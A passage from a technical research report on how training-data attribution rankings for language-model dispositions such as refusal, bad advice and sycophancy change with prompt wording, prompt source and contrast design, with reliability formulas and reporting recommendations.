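In a fixed-completion design, the researcher chooses a completion for each scenario and attributes its log-probability under every wording. Kowal and colleagues give the general form, a loss summed over fixed pairs of prompts and answers. Habibi and colleagues use the phrase "I can't" for all prompts. Only the prompt's text differs between wordings, so any change in the ranking comes from the effect of that text on the gradient.

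The drawback is that the ranking depends on the words of the chosen completion. Habibi and colleagues added "I can't provide this." to the start of the refusals in their training pairs to match the phrase they measured. This match remains however the prompt is worded, so it could make the ranking look more stable than it would be for refusals in general.

In a new-completion design, the researcher samples and scores fresh answers for each wording, as Paulo and colleagues do with ten answers per question. This is closer to what would happen if someone else wrote the prompts. But two runs on the same wording would also differ, so the design needs a repeat run as a control.

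| What the researcher changes | What can move the ranking |
|---|---|
| Only the sampled completions | Sampling noise |
| The wording, with completions and scores kept | The gradient |
| The wording that the judge sees, and nothing else | The scores |
| The wording, with new completions and scores | The answers, the scores, the gradient and sampling noise |

Estimating the expected score under a new wording $x'$ from the old completions would require weighting each completion by $p_\theta(y\mid x')/p_\theta(y\mid x)$. These ratios become extreme for long answers. If each of 300 tokens is 2% less probable under the new wording, the ratio is $0.98^{300}$, or about 0.002. With ratios this extreme, a few completions will dominate the estimate.

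It is better to treat the two designs as measuring different things and not to compare their rankings with each other. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows how much the choice of measurement function can matter. For the same queries, it ranked training images by influence on the loss and then by influence on the raw output for the correct class. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.41 on one image collection and 0.50 on another. A researcher who changed the wording and the design together could mistake such a difference for an effect of the wording.

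### Finding a document from its paraphrase

The closest experiments test whether the gradient of a reworded training example is still most similar to the gradient of the original. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, took 988 prompt-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini reword both the prompts and the answers. They compared the gradient of each paraphrase with the gradients of the original and four other examples with similar vocabulary. The original had the highest cosine similarity 99.3% of the time.

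When they kept the reworded prompts but let the model write its own answers, the success rate fell to 21.8%. Guessing would give 20%, and with 988 examples the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the result is indistinguishable from chance. Using only selected parts of the model's gradient raised the success rate to about 36%, but they chose those parts for their accuracy on this same task.

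These results are weaker evidence than they appear to be that new completions destabilize attribution and paraphrase alone does not, because no run paired the original prompts with new answers. The drop could come almost entirely from replacing the answer, which was usually much longer than the prompt (the median answer had 369 tokens and the median prompt 21). A new answer may also differ in substance from the one in the training data, in which case the original example need not be its main influence. Finally, a disposition depends on what the gradients of many prompts have in common, whereas this test depends on what distinguishes one example from another, so a method could fail the test and still rank documents consistently for a disposition.

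Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) used far more candidates in an older experiment, reported in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. They trained the small GPT-2 model and added up how much each training text lowered the loss on a test text over all training steps. They made the test texts by having GPT-4 rewrite a training text to varying degrees. The table gives the average rank of the original among about 320,000 texts.

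| Test text | In-Run Data Shapley (second order) | Influence function | BM25 (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Significant paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

Rank 32 is still within the top 0.01%, so the method evidently still ranks the original highly after a good deal of rewriting. But a top-10 list that contained the original after a light paraphrase would typically lose it after a heavy one. The experiment follows one known source and does not show how much the rest of the ranking moved. Like the test by Hinterleitner and colleagues, it rewrites a whole training text, whereas a prompt that measures a disposition may not resemble any training document.

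### Wordings within scenarios

The variance decomposition from the previous section can separate the effect of wording from that of the scenario. Let $S_{isv}$ be the score of document $i$ on wording $v$ of scenario $s$. Apart from terms that shift all documents equally,

$$S_{isv}=\alpha_i+\eta_{is}+\varepsilon_{isv}.$$

The document effect $\alpha_i$ is as before. The old interaction term now has two parts. One, $\eta_{is}$, is the extra influence of the document on a particular scenario, however someone words it. The other, $\varepsilon_{isv}$, is specific to one wording. With $n_s$ scenarios in $w$ wordings each, reliability is

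$$R=\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\dfrac{\sigma_\eta^2}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n_s w}}.$$

Adding more wordings reduces only the document-by-wording term. This example uses a document variance of 1, a document-by-scenario variance of 6 and a document-by-wording variance of 3. These values are invented because nobody has published estimates for a disposition. A researcher who can run 120 prompts has the following options.

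| Scenarios | Wordings of each | Noise variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.275 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.525 | 0.66 |

With 12 scenarios, even an unlimited number of wordings would raise the reliability to only $1/(1+6/12)=0.67$. Ten ways of asking about a pan of burning oil will all tend to favour documents about kitchen fires, so testing whether those documents matter for harmful advice in general requires other scenarios. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 requires 81 scenarios with one wording each, and at least 54 no matter how many wordings each has.

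The design effect used for the bootstrap gives the same result. The 120 prompts come in groups of ten wordings, and with a correlation of $6/9$ between wordings in the same group, they are equivalent to about 17 independent prompts.

Additional wordings make sense when scenarios are scarce, for instance if each comes from a real incident. If a new scenario costs $c_s$ to obtain and each wording costs $c_w$ to write and process, the best number of wordings per scenario is roughly

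$$w=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_w}\cdot\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\eta^2}}.$$

With the variances above, two wordings per scenario are better than one only if a scenario takes more than four times as many resources as a wording.

The researcher can estimate all three variances from the variances and covariances of the score matrix's columns, taken over the documents. The expected covariance is $\sigma_\alpha^2$ for two columns from different scenarios and $\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\eta^2$ for two wordings of one scenario, and the expected variance of a single column is the sum of all three variances. In the example these are 1, 7 and 10, so prompts from different scenarios correlate at 0.10 and rewordings of one scenario at 0.70. If the researcher sampled new completions for each wording, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ includes sampling noise, which the repeat run can measure. If two runs on the same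 wording correlate at 0.80, then 2 of the 3 units of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are sampling noise and 1 is due to the wording.

The formula assumes that each scenario's wordings are unrelated to those of the others. A template that wraps every scenario in the same sentences breaks this assumption, because a document that happens to match the template scores higher on every prompt. Suppose this effect adds a variance of 0.5. Two sets of 120 scenarios in the same template would correlate at 0.95, but two sets in different templates would correlate at only 0.63. If each set instead rotated ten templates of its own among its scenarios, the correlation would be 0.89. Varying the phrasing from one scenario to the next can raise the correlation considerably and requires no extra prompts, whereas repeating each scenario in several phrasings uses up the available prompts.

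### Paraphrase or a different question

It is often debatable whether a reworded prompt is still the same question. Paulo and colleagues' questions include "Can I go scuba diving without any training?" and a long message from someone who has been given diving equipment, finds the course too expensive and plans to try the sea tomorrow. Both concern diving without training, but the second describes an imminent danger and a confident user, so a good answer to it would be more urgent. For measuring harmful advice, these are separate but closely related scenarios.

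Rewording a prompt is especially likely to disturb measurements of sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) measures sycophancy under several framings, one of which opens with "I am completely sure my approach to this is the right one." That sentence keeps the topic the same but adds pressure on the model to agree, which is part of what a sycophancy prompt is supposed to control. The framing is therefore unsuitable as a paraphrase, though it is useful for studying the effect of pressure.

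Some evidence suggests that this distinction also matters inside the model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect sycophancy. The probe also worked on close paraphrases and new questions. When the user instead challenged an answer the model had already given, the probe's accuracy at the original threshold fell to about 50%, or chance level. It still ranked sycophantic cases above others fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8.

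In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared paraphrasing with a change of setting more directly. They asked language models to choose between pairs of countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. They posed the question either alone or as part of a task, such as writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. They call this task the deployment context. For Llama-3.3-70B, they also tried paraphrases and different sampling temperatures.

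| Change | Comparisons with a significant difference | Expected by chance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 7.5 |
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 3 |

Chance could explain the paraphrase result, because three or more such results would turn up about one time in five if the comparisons were independent. Chance clearly does not explain the effect of context, which also shifted all five tested models in the same direction. Relative to each model's average, the video script moved preferences towards countries of the Global South and the bare question moved them towards the Global North, so asking more questions in a single context would not have averaged out the shift.

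These results concern what a model chooses, not which training documents influence the choice. They suggest that a faithful paraphrase will seldom change a forced choice between two options. Free-form advice can vary more. A model can give identical answers to two wordings whose gradients differ, so stable choices do not guarantee stable document rankings.

### A test of wording

A test for a disposition could combine the pieces above as follows.

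1. Write at least 24 scenarios, and more if possible, with three wordings of each. Use more than one paraphraser, since each has its own style. GPT-4o-mini turned "The question is relatively broad" into "The inquiry is quite extensive", and a paraphraser with a taste for formal language would also tidy up the slang and panic in many safety questions.
2. Have someone who did not write the wordings check that the facts, the request, the user's apparent confidence and the required form of answer are unchanged. A useful check is whether the same reply would be right for all three. An instruction to preserve the meaning is not enough. Hinterleitner and colleagues gave one, and in a few cases the paraphraser carried out the prompt instead of rewording it, for example by translating a German sentence that the prompt asked the model to translate.
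3. Score the documents on every wording with the completions fixed. Then repeat with new completions, and run one wording twice.
4. Form three versions of the prompt set, each with one wording of every scenario, and rank the documents separately for each version. Assign wordings to versions at random, unless the aim is to compare particular styles.
5. Compare the agreement between versions with the agreement between disjoint sets of scenarios of the same size.

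The last step prevents the common mistake of treating a high correlation between rewordings as evidence that the attributions would hold for new scenarios. With the variances from the earlier example, two versions of the same 12 scenarios would correlate at 0.86, but two separate sets of 12 would correlate at 0.57. The first figure is high mainly because both versions share the same scenarios.

### Documents with the same content

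When two wordings produce different lists, the documents on them may still say the same thing. Suppose 50 training documents recommend throwing water on burning oil. Each one's score consists of a large part that they all share and a small part that depends on how closely its phrasing matches the prompt. Rewording the prompt changes the small parts, and so changes which documents rank highest. If the top ten are effectively a random draw from these 50 each time, two lists will share two documents on average, an overlap of 0.2, although every document on both lists gives the same bad advice.

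Some attribution methods divide the credit among similar documents. In the second-order version of the method by Wang and colleagues, a document's value falls when the training data contains many others like it. This can lower a group of similar documents to the cutoff, where small differences in the prompt's wording determine which of them make the list.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of redundancy in a setting where the correct attributions were known. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and varied the number of differently worded documents stating each fact from 1 to 50. The queries used phrasing that did not occur in these documents. For a fact stated in $N$ documents, they measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top $N$. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from 0.70 to 0.45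 for EK-FAC, and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients.

So interchangeable documents cannot explain everything. EK-FAC scores far above the 0.02 expected from a random ranking with 50 facts and 50 documents for each, but more than half of its top 50 documents do not state the fact in question. If a new wording replaced some entries on such a list, the replacements might well be irrelevant.

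In another condition, Yu and colleagues added documents that had the same format as the query but described an unrelated function. TRAK's share dropped to zero, and EK-FAC's also fell. This suggests that changing a prompt's format could bring up documents that share the new format, though the study did not compare different phrasings of one query. Part of the problem was that averaging over each document diluted the relevant evidence, which sat in a few tokens. For one simple gradient method, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens and using log-odds gradients raised the share from 0.01 to 1.00. Nobody has yet tested whether these changes also make rankings more stable under rewording.

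To find out which kind of change has occurred, a researcher can label the documents by content before comparing the lists, then check whether the entries that differ belong to the same groups, as when measuring group-level agreement. Even if they do, neither list is enough to act on. Deleting ten of the 50 documents about burning oil would leave 40 that teach the same thing, so a developer who finds such a group should look for the rest of it before retraining.

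## Prompts from a different source or of a different type

Rewording a set of prompts keeps the same scenarios. A second team measuring the same disposition would more likely write its own scenarios or take them from another dataset, and its prompts could differ from the first team's in topic, length, tone and format at the same time. Using more prompts from one source averages out the quirks of individual prompts, but not the features they all share.

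Let $S_{igj}$ be the score of document $i$ on prompt $j$ from source $g$. Apart from terms that shift all documents equally,

$$S_{igj}=\alpha_i+b_{ig}+\gamma_{igj}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the document's average influence over all the sources that researchers would accept as measuring the disposition, $b_{ig}$ is its extra influence on prompts from source $g$, and $\gamma_{igj}$ varies from prompt to prompt. Resampling a single prompt set cannot separate $b_{ig}$ from $\alpha_i$, but a second source makes the separation possible. With $n$ prompts in each set, the expected correlations between two sets are

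$$R_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\gamma^2/n},\qquad R_{\text{between}}=\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\gamma^2/n}.$$

The table uses invented variances of 1 for documents, 0.5 for sources and 15 for single prompts.

| Prompts in each set | Two sets from one source | Two sets from different sources |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
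| 40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 160 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The correlation between sources cannot exceed $1/1.5=0.67$, however many prompts each source supplies. Using more sources raises this limit. If the 160 prompts in each set were spread over four sources, and the two sets had no source in common, the sets would correlate at 0.82 instead of 0.63.

Research on search engines offers an analogy with very large samples. A document's retrievability is the number of queries for which a search engine returns it among the first few results. It is a sum over queries, much as an influence score for a disposition is an average over prompts. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, computed retrievability for every document in three collections, keeping the search method the same and changing only the queries. Four query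 sets came from different procedures for generating queries from the documents, and a fifth came from a log of real AOL searches. Every set had more than a million queries, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement between the resulting scores.

In the news collection, Kendall's correlation was below 0.2 for eight of the ten pairs of query sets. Agreement was low to moderate in the other two collections, at 0.30 to 0.57 for web pages and 0.23 to 0.54 for Wikipedia. Sinha and colleagues describe the correlations as negligible for almost all pairs, which is accurate only for the news collection. In all three collections, the generated set that agreed best with the real searches consisted of phrases with the grammatical patterns typical of queries. These results show that even very large query sets can rank documents differently, but they cannot be used to predict how far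 attributions would disagree, because a keyword search depends on the exact words of a query more directly than a gradient does.

### Comparing agreement within and between sources

Rankings from two sources can also disagree simply because both prompt sets are small. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the document scores from sources A and B, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of the two sets, the corrected correlation is

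$$r^*_{AB}=\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}.$$

The correction for attenuation estimates how closely the rankings would agree if each source supplied an unlimited number of prompts. Suppose that split halves give reliabilities of 0.75 for source A and 0.82 for source B, and that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.50. The corrected correlation is $0.50/\sqrt{0.75\times0.82}=0.64$. Small samples therefore explain part of the disagreement, but much of it would remain however many prompts were used.

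The corrected correlation can be computed from the score matrix without any splitting, as $c_{AB}/\sqrt{c_{AA}\,c_{BB}}$. Here $c_{AA}$, $c_{BB}$ and $c_{AB}$ are the average covariances between two prompts' columns for pairs within A, pairs within B and pairs with one prompt from each source. Each covariance is taken over documents. Two wordings of one scenario should not count as a pair, because their similarity would inflate the agreement within a source.

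With a few dozen prompts per source, the estimate can be far off and can even exceed 1. Recomputing it with each scenario left out in turn gives a standard error. The bootstrap is less suitable here because it would pair copies of the same prompt.

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain a low value:

1. Pool the scenarios from both sources.
2. Deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
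3. Rank the documents with each set and correlate the two rankings.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times, and see how often the correlation is as low as the one between the actual sources.

With the variances in the table and 40 prompts per source, randomly mixed sets would correlate at about 0.77, while the actual sources would correlate at about 0.53.

Spearman's correction does not apply to top-k lists, but one can compare lists from prompt sets of equal size directly. To do this, one can split the prompts from each source, A and B, in half at random and make a top-k list from each half. One can then compare the overlap between a list from A and a list from B with the overlap between the two lists from A, and with the overlap between the two lists from B.

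### A flawed source or a different disposition

A corrected correlation well below 1 has two possible explanations. One source may have a flaw, such as an answer format that favours certain documents, in which case the developer should repair or drop its prompts. Or both sources may work as intended but measure different dispositions, such as volunteering harmful advice and giving it on request. Neither ranking is then wrong, but averaging them could hide documents that matter for only one of the behaviours, so the developer has to decide which behaviour to change.

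Tests of language models show how easily the two explanations mix. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares several ways of ranking models by persuasiveness. Eight were individually reliable, but their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised this to 0.34, because some models had scored lower for declining tasks rather than for lacking skill. One test built on false claims had been measuring willingness as well as skill, and counting only the paragraphs that supported the claim changed its average agreement with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. Whether this is a flaw depends on the question, because a model that refuses to argue for falsehoods is less dangerous. These are rankings of models, not of training documents, but document rankings could also disagree when prompts differ in how often the model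 refuses.

If the researcher suspects a particular feature, the simplest check is to change it. For example, rewriting A's scenarios in B's format and ranking the documents again shows how much of the gap comes from format. A broader check again uses an unrelated disposition for comparison, following a design that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed for psychological tests in 1959. If A's and B's rankings for harmful advice correlate at 0.4, but A's rankings for harmful advice and for bullet-point use correlate at 0.7, then A's prompts probably favour the same documents whatever the researcher is trying to measure.

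Retraining gives the most direct evidence. Remove each source's top documents in turn, retrain, and measure the behaviour on new prompts of both kinds.

| Removing A's list reduces the behaviour on | Removing B's list reduces the behaviour on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A's prompts only | B's prompts only | Two dispositions |
| Both | Both | One disposition that many documents teach |
| Neither | Both | A flaw in source A |

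"Reduces" here means by clearly more than removing a random list of the same length.

### Three groups of questions about bad advice

The bad-advice study by Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI includes an experiment close to this design. Most of the study's results concern OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it separately on the car, career and education advice, and counted a completion as misaligned if the judge scored it below 3 on the scale from 0 to 9.

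They tested the rankings by filtering the data and retraining, with 12 runs per condition (four initializations times three data orders). Training on the full career advice dataset produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the rate to about 40%, removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. When they sorted the examples into tenths by predicted influence and trained a model on each tenth alone, the misalignment rate generally rose with predicted influence. Compared with a random tenth, the rate was about 20 percentage points lower for the bottom tenth and about 20 points higher for the top tenth.

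For each dataset, they then ranked the examples three times, using 22, 36 and all 44 questions, trained on each tenth of each ranking, and measured misalignment on all 44 questions. The relationship between a tenth's position and the misalignment rate was very similar for all three rankings. Half of the evaluation questions were not used in the 22-question ranking, so the result does not depend on using the same questions for ranking and testing.

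To test the effect of question type, Paulo and colleagues divided the questions into three groups of about 15. The groups cover persona and worldview ("What are your political beliefs?"), everyday interpersonal advice ("I've had enough of my husband."), and safety and harm (such as what to do if a child may have swallowed a battery). The safety questions resemble the training data most and usually drew the most misaligned answers. Rankings from any one group still predicted misalignment on the other two. Using questions from the matching group gave at most a small advantage.

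This is the best available evidence that an attribution for a disposition can still work when the question type changes. However, it shows only that the rankings lead to similar outcomes, with no reported correlation or overlap between the rankings themselves. Rankings can differ considerably and still lead to similar outcomes. For example, if two rankings each correlate at 0.6 with the documents' true effects and their errors are independent, training on successive tenths of either ranking will give the same results. Yet the two rankings will correlate with each other at only 0.36 and, if the scores are normally distributed, share about a quarter of their top tenth.

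Their comparison of different models shows that this can happen in practice. Influence scores from different models had correlations of mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some were negative on the other two datasets. Even so, filtering OLMo's training data by another model's scores tended to shift misalignment in the expected direction, though usually by less than filtering by OLMo's own scores. Scores from two seeds of the same model correlate at 0.75 to 0.85, so a corrected correlation of about 0.8 between question groups would mean that changing the type of question matters about as much as retraining the model. Without the correction, groups of 15 questions might look far less consistent than they are. If it takes 13.3 prompts to reach a reliability of 0.5, as in an earlier example, two groups of 15 that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at only 0.53.

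All the questions also came from one pool, which combines two published sets. They share a judge and a chat format, and many have the same informal tone. A feature common to the whole pool would affect the rankings from all three groups equally. The experiment therefore tests whether the rankings hold when the topic changes within a pool, but not whether they hold when the questions come from a different author.

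The ranked examples suggest that topic mattered so little because some examples may teach giving bad advice more strongly than others. If so, almost any question that reveals the habit would produce a similar ranking. The highest-scoring career advice is flatly wrong, such as telling someone who wants to advance in digital marketing to avoid all courses. Much of the lowest-scoring advice is mediocre but nearly reasonable, such as suggesting a beginners' course to an experienced engineer. Influence correlated moderately with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was. Training on only the least influential 20% also reduced bad advice within the training topic, from about 95% of answers to slightly below 80%.

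### Why harmless prompts changed the refusal ranking

In the refusal study by Habibi and colleagues, adding harmless prompts lowered the correlation between document rankings to between 0.63 and 0.72. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Paulo and colleagues, who measured outcomes after retraining rather than how well the rankings agreed. Everything in the bad-advice experiment could have occurred with a correlation of 0.65 between question groups.

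The changes to the prompts also differed in whether they altered what was being measured. All three groups of bad-advice questions measure how misaligned the answers are, but adding harmless requests to a refusal test changes what counts as success. A training example that teaches the model to refuse everything would rank high on harmful prompts alone but much lower on a test of whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

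A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let $a_i$ be a document's effect on refusing harmful requests and $c_i$ its effect on refusing harmless ones. A test that uses only harmful prompts ranks documents by $a_i$, while a test of whether the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests ranks them roughly by $a_i-c_i$. If the two effects are uncorrelated and equally variable, the rankings correlate at $1/\sqrt2=0.71$, however many prompts are used. The refusal study's scores come from a fitted surrogate, not simple differences, so the similarity between 0.71 and the reported figures may be a coincidence.

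The training data also differed. Every example in the bad-advice datasets teaches something harmful, so the examples differ mainly in strength. Half of the refusal study's examples teach refusal and half teach compliance, so a document could more easily matter on one type of prompt and not on another.

The two studies suggest that new topics disrupt a ranking less than a new criterion for good behaviour does. This conclusion is tentative because there is only one study of each kind, and they used different models and methods.

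### The target property or a feature that accompanies it

Every prompt has features besides the one the researcher wants to measure. A question that invites harmful advice might also be short, casually worded and about medicine. If influence scores depend on these other features, attribution will identify different training documents when the prompts come from a source where those features differ.

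Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* with properties they could remove from the training data: four grammatical rules and a collection of facts. For each rule, they trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that show the rule. For the facts, they removed sentences that mention the entities involved. They kept the test items that only the full-corpus model got right and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the relevant property. They used small GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

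The table gives results for the largest model with K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC. The scores are contrasts between the correct and incorrect sentence of each pair. The last column covers a wider set of test items.

| Rule | Correct and incorrect sentence | Test items | Top ten with the property | Of retrieved sentences with the property, share with the test item's own word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
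| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few / all cars | 69 | 86% | 89% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 51% | 79% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 50% | 99% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 354 | 30% | 96% |

For facts, no method exceeded 35% on one corpus or 26% on the other. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, for example Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%, but they overlap with the other groups because most mention a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text. The attribution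 method itself can therefore favour an accompanying feature.

A sentence may be a valid attribution even if it lacks the target property. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", and they found a related feature of this kind in most of the other highly ranked sentences for the grammatical rules. But they did not retrain without those sentences, so the sentences' importance remains a plausible guess. Facts are harder to judge because the model had other ways to learn them. Removing the sentences for the Wikipedia facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

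The table's last column shows that when the method found sentences illustrating the rule, nearly all of them contained the same word as the test item. The method would therefore find different documents for prompts with "himself" than for prompts with "themselves", although both test the same rule. Averaging over prompts with many different words would spread the credit across more documents, but only if the source of the prompts includes those words. The study covers grammar and facts in small models with one training seed, so its percentages do not carry over to refusal or flattery. It does show that a ranking can identify documents related to a behaviour and still depend on incidental features of the prompts.

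### What a contrast removes

One way to remove a known accompanying feature is to compare two prompts that both have it. Influence is linear in the gradient of the measurement function, so the difference between a document's scores on prompts $x^+$ and $x^-$ equals its influence on the difference $f(x^+)-f(x^-)$. Any part that the two gradients share cancels. Suppose a training sentence about a boy and his knee scores 6 on both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", while "He taught himself to cook" scores 4 on the first and 1 on the second. The knee sentence ranks higher on the grammatical prompt alone, but the contrast gives it 0 and the other sentence 3.

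Sindlinger and colleagues compared rankings with and without the contrast, and the benefit of the extra prompts depended on the behaviour. For quantifiers, word order and facts, the correct sentence alone did nearly as well. For reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", rankings with the contrast found the target property much more often.

The centred scores in the bad-advice study apply the same idea to completions. Suppose that the gradients of a question's completions have a common part $c$ and a part $\ell_k v$ that grows with some feature $\ell_k$, such as length. Weighting them by the centred scores gives

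$$\frac1K\sum_k(r_k-\bar r)(c+\ell_k v)=\operatorname{cov}(r,\ell)\,v.$$

The common part disappears, but length still affects the gradient if misaligned answers tend to be shorter or longer than aligned ones. A researcher can check any measurable feature for this effect by correlating it with the judge's scores within each question.

Matched prompts have the same limitation, since a contrast keeps every difference between the two prompts in a pair. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" name different countries, so contrasting them can favour any sentence that mentions France. Two teams could also choose different counterparts for the same prompt. "Herself" is only one of several wrong pronouns, and "themselves" would give a different contrast.

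Scaling two prompts' gradients to length one before subtracting them can prevent the part they share from cancelling. Suppose a document's normalised gradient has an inner product of 8 with the shared part and 0 with the rest. Its contrast should be 0. But if the prompt gradients have lengths 20 and 10, and the software scales them first, the contrast is $8/20-8/10=-0.4$. Subtracting the gradients before scaling avoids this.

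Contrasts can also be noisy. If two rankings each have reliability $R$, correlate at $r$ with each other, and have equal variances and independent errors, the reliability of their difference is

$$R_{\text{diff}}=\frac{R-r}{1-r}.$$

With $R=0.90$ and $r=0.80$, it is only 0.50. This can happen when a researcher subtracts the ranking for one set of harmless prompts from the ranking for an unrelated set of harmful ones. Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar length, tone and format helps, because the errors within a pair are similar and partly cancel.

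Even a well-matched contrast may not measure what a developer wants to know. A training example that makes the model refuse everything affects both prompts in a harmful and harmless pair equally, so its effect cancels out. This is appropriate if the developer wants the model to tell the requests apart, but it leaves out part of the reason the model refuses harmful requests at all.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) contrasts whole models. The researchers fine-tuned four models on harmful advice and, separately, on good advice from the same field, so that the effects of the field would cancel. They then compared the internal features of each pair of models on 44 prompts. Most of the 200 features that increased most, and of the 200 that decreased most, still appeared unrelated to alignment and concerned matters such as conversation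 structure, so the researchers selected features by hand. Strengthening the selected features produced misaligned answers far more often than strengthening random features from the same list of 200, but the size of a feature's change did not predict its effect. The prompts trace back to one of the published sets behind the bad-advice questions, so a flaw in that set could affect both studies.

They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. Ranking by activation does not estimate influence, so this result does not count against influence functions. However, it does mean that a list of documents can match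 a disposition in content but lack the form needed to teach it to a model.

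## Reporting how far an attribution depends on its prompts

A published list of influential documents does not show how much of the list would stay the same with a new set of prompts. The researcher who made the list can measure this with the methods above, mostly without further model training, and report the results in about a page.

| What to report | Error it helps to expose |
|---|---|
| Source of the prompts and the full list | A bias common to all the prompts, such as a single answer format |
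| Numbers of scenarios, wordings and completions, and of prompts that dropped out | A few scenarios that look like a large sample |
| Measurement function, sign convention and attribution method | A difference in method that looks like an effect of the prompts |
| List length $k$, fixed before ranking | A length chosen because agreement happens to be high there |
| Correlation and overlap between disjoint halves, with the correlation also corrected to full size | A ranking that depends on which scenarios happened to be in the set |
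| Inclusion frequency beside each named document | A document that owes its place to one or two prompts |
| Agreement with a second prompt source | A ranking that holds only for one author's prompts |
| Agreement by chance, with an unrelated disposition, and between training seeds | Agreement that has nothing to do with the disposition, or variation that comes from training |
| The score matrix | Mistakes in the other entries, which a reader can then recompute |

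The number of scenarios is the most important count. A set of 800 completions may come from 800 scenarios or only eight, and extra completions cannot make up for a lack of scenarios.

A report that gives a split-half figure should state the size of the halves and whether the figure includes the Spearman-Brown correction. A figure of 0.89 means that the halves correlated at 0.80 if it is corrected, or that the full set has a reliability of 0.94 if it is raw. The correction does not apply to overlap, so the report should give the measured overlap between halves.

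Fixing the list length $k$ in advance prevents researchers from choosing it after they see the results. That choice can decide the result, as in the earlier example, where the overlap was 0 for lists of three and 1 for lists of six.

The sign convention matters because, as Schoenegger and Roth point out, gradient-based studies can retrieve either the documents with the most positive scores or those with the largest absolute scores. The second list mixes documents that strengthen the behaviour with documents that weaken it. The attribution method can matter even more. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* ranked training images twice, once by the effect of a single training step and once by an inverse-Hessian estimate of the effect of re-optimizing the model. For the same test images, Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was only 0.04 on one image collection and 0.06 on another. A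 reader who compared two laboratories' rankings without knowing that their methods differed might wrongly attribute the disagreement to the prompts.

Inclusion frequencies are easier to interpret than some other measures of a document's stability. *f-INE* (2025) divides the standard deviation of each example's score over three training seeds by the absolute value of its mean. Averaged over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for its scores than for those of LESS. But the ratio becomes very large when the mean is near zero. An example with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a ratio of 10, while one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.1. Examples with scores too close to zero to be listed can therefore dominate the average.

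The reference points are most informative when only one thing changes at a time. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranks a model's input variables instead of its training examples, but the same problem arises. When each training seed had its own split into training and test data, 37% of variable pairs had an unstable order. When only the seed changed, the figure was 23%. The paper attributes the difference to the test set, although the training data also changed.

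### Matching stability to the claim

A researcher who quotes a document as a source of the behaviour needs that document to stay on the list when the prompts change. Habibi and colleagues, for example, name the request "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English", with its refusal, as the training pair that most increased one feature's association with refusal. To judge this claim, a reader would need to know how often the pair ranks first under other prompts. If most documents on a list have low inclusion frequencies, the researcher can still quote a few as examples of what ranks highly, but not as the documents responsible for the behaviour.

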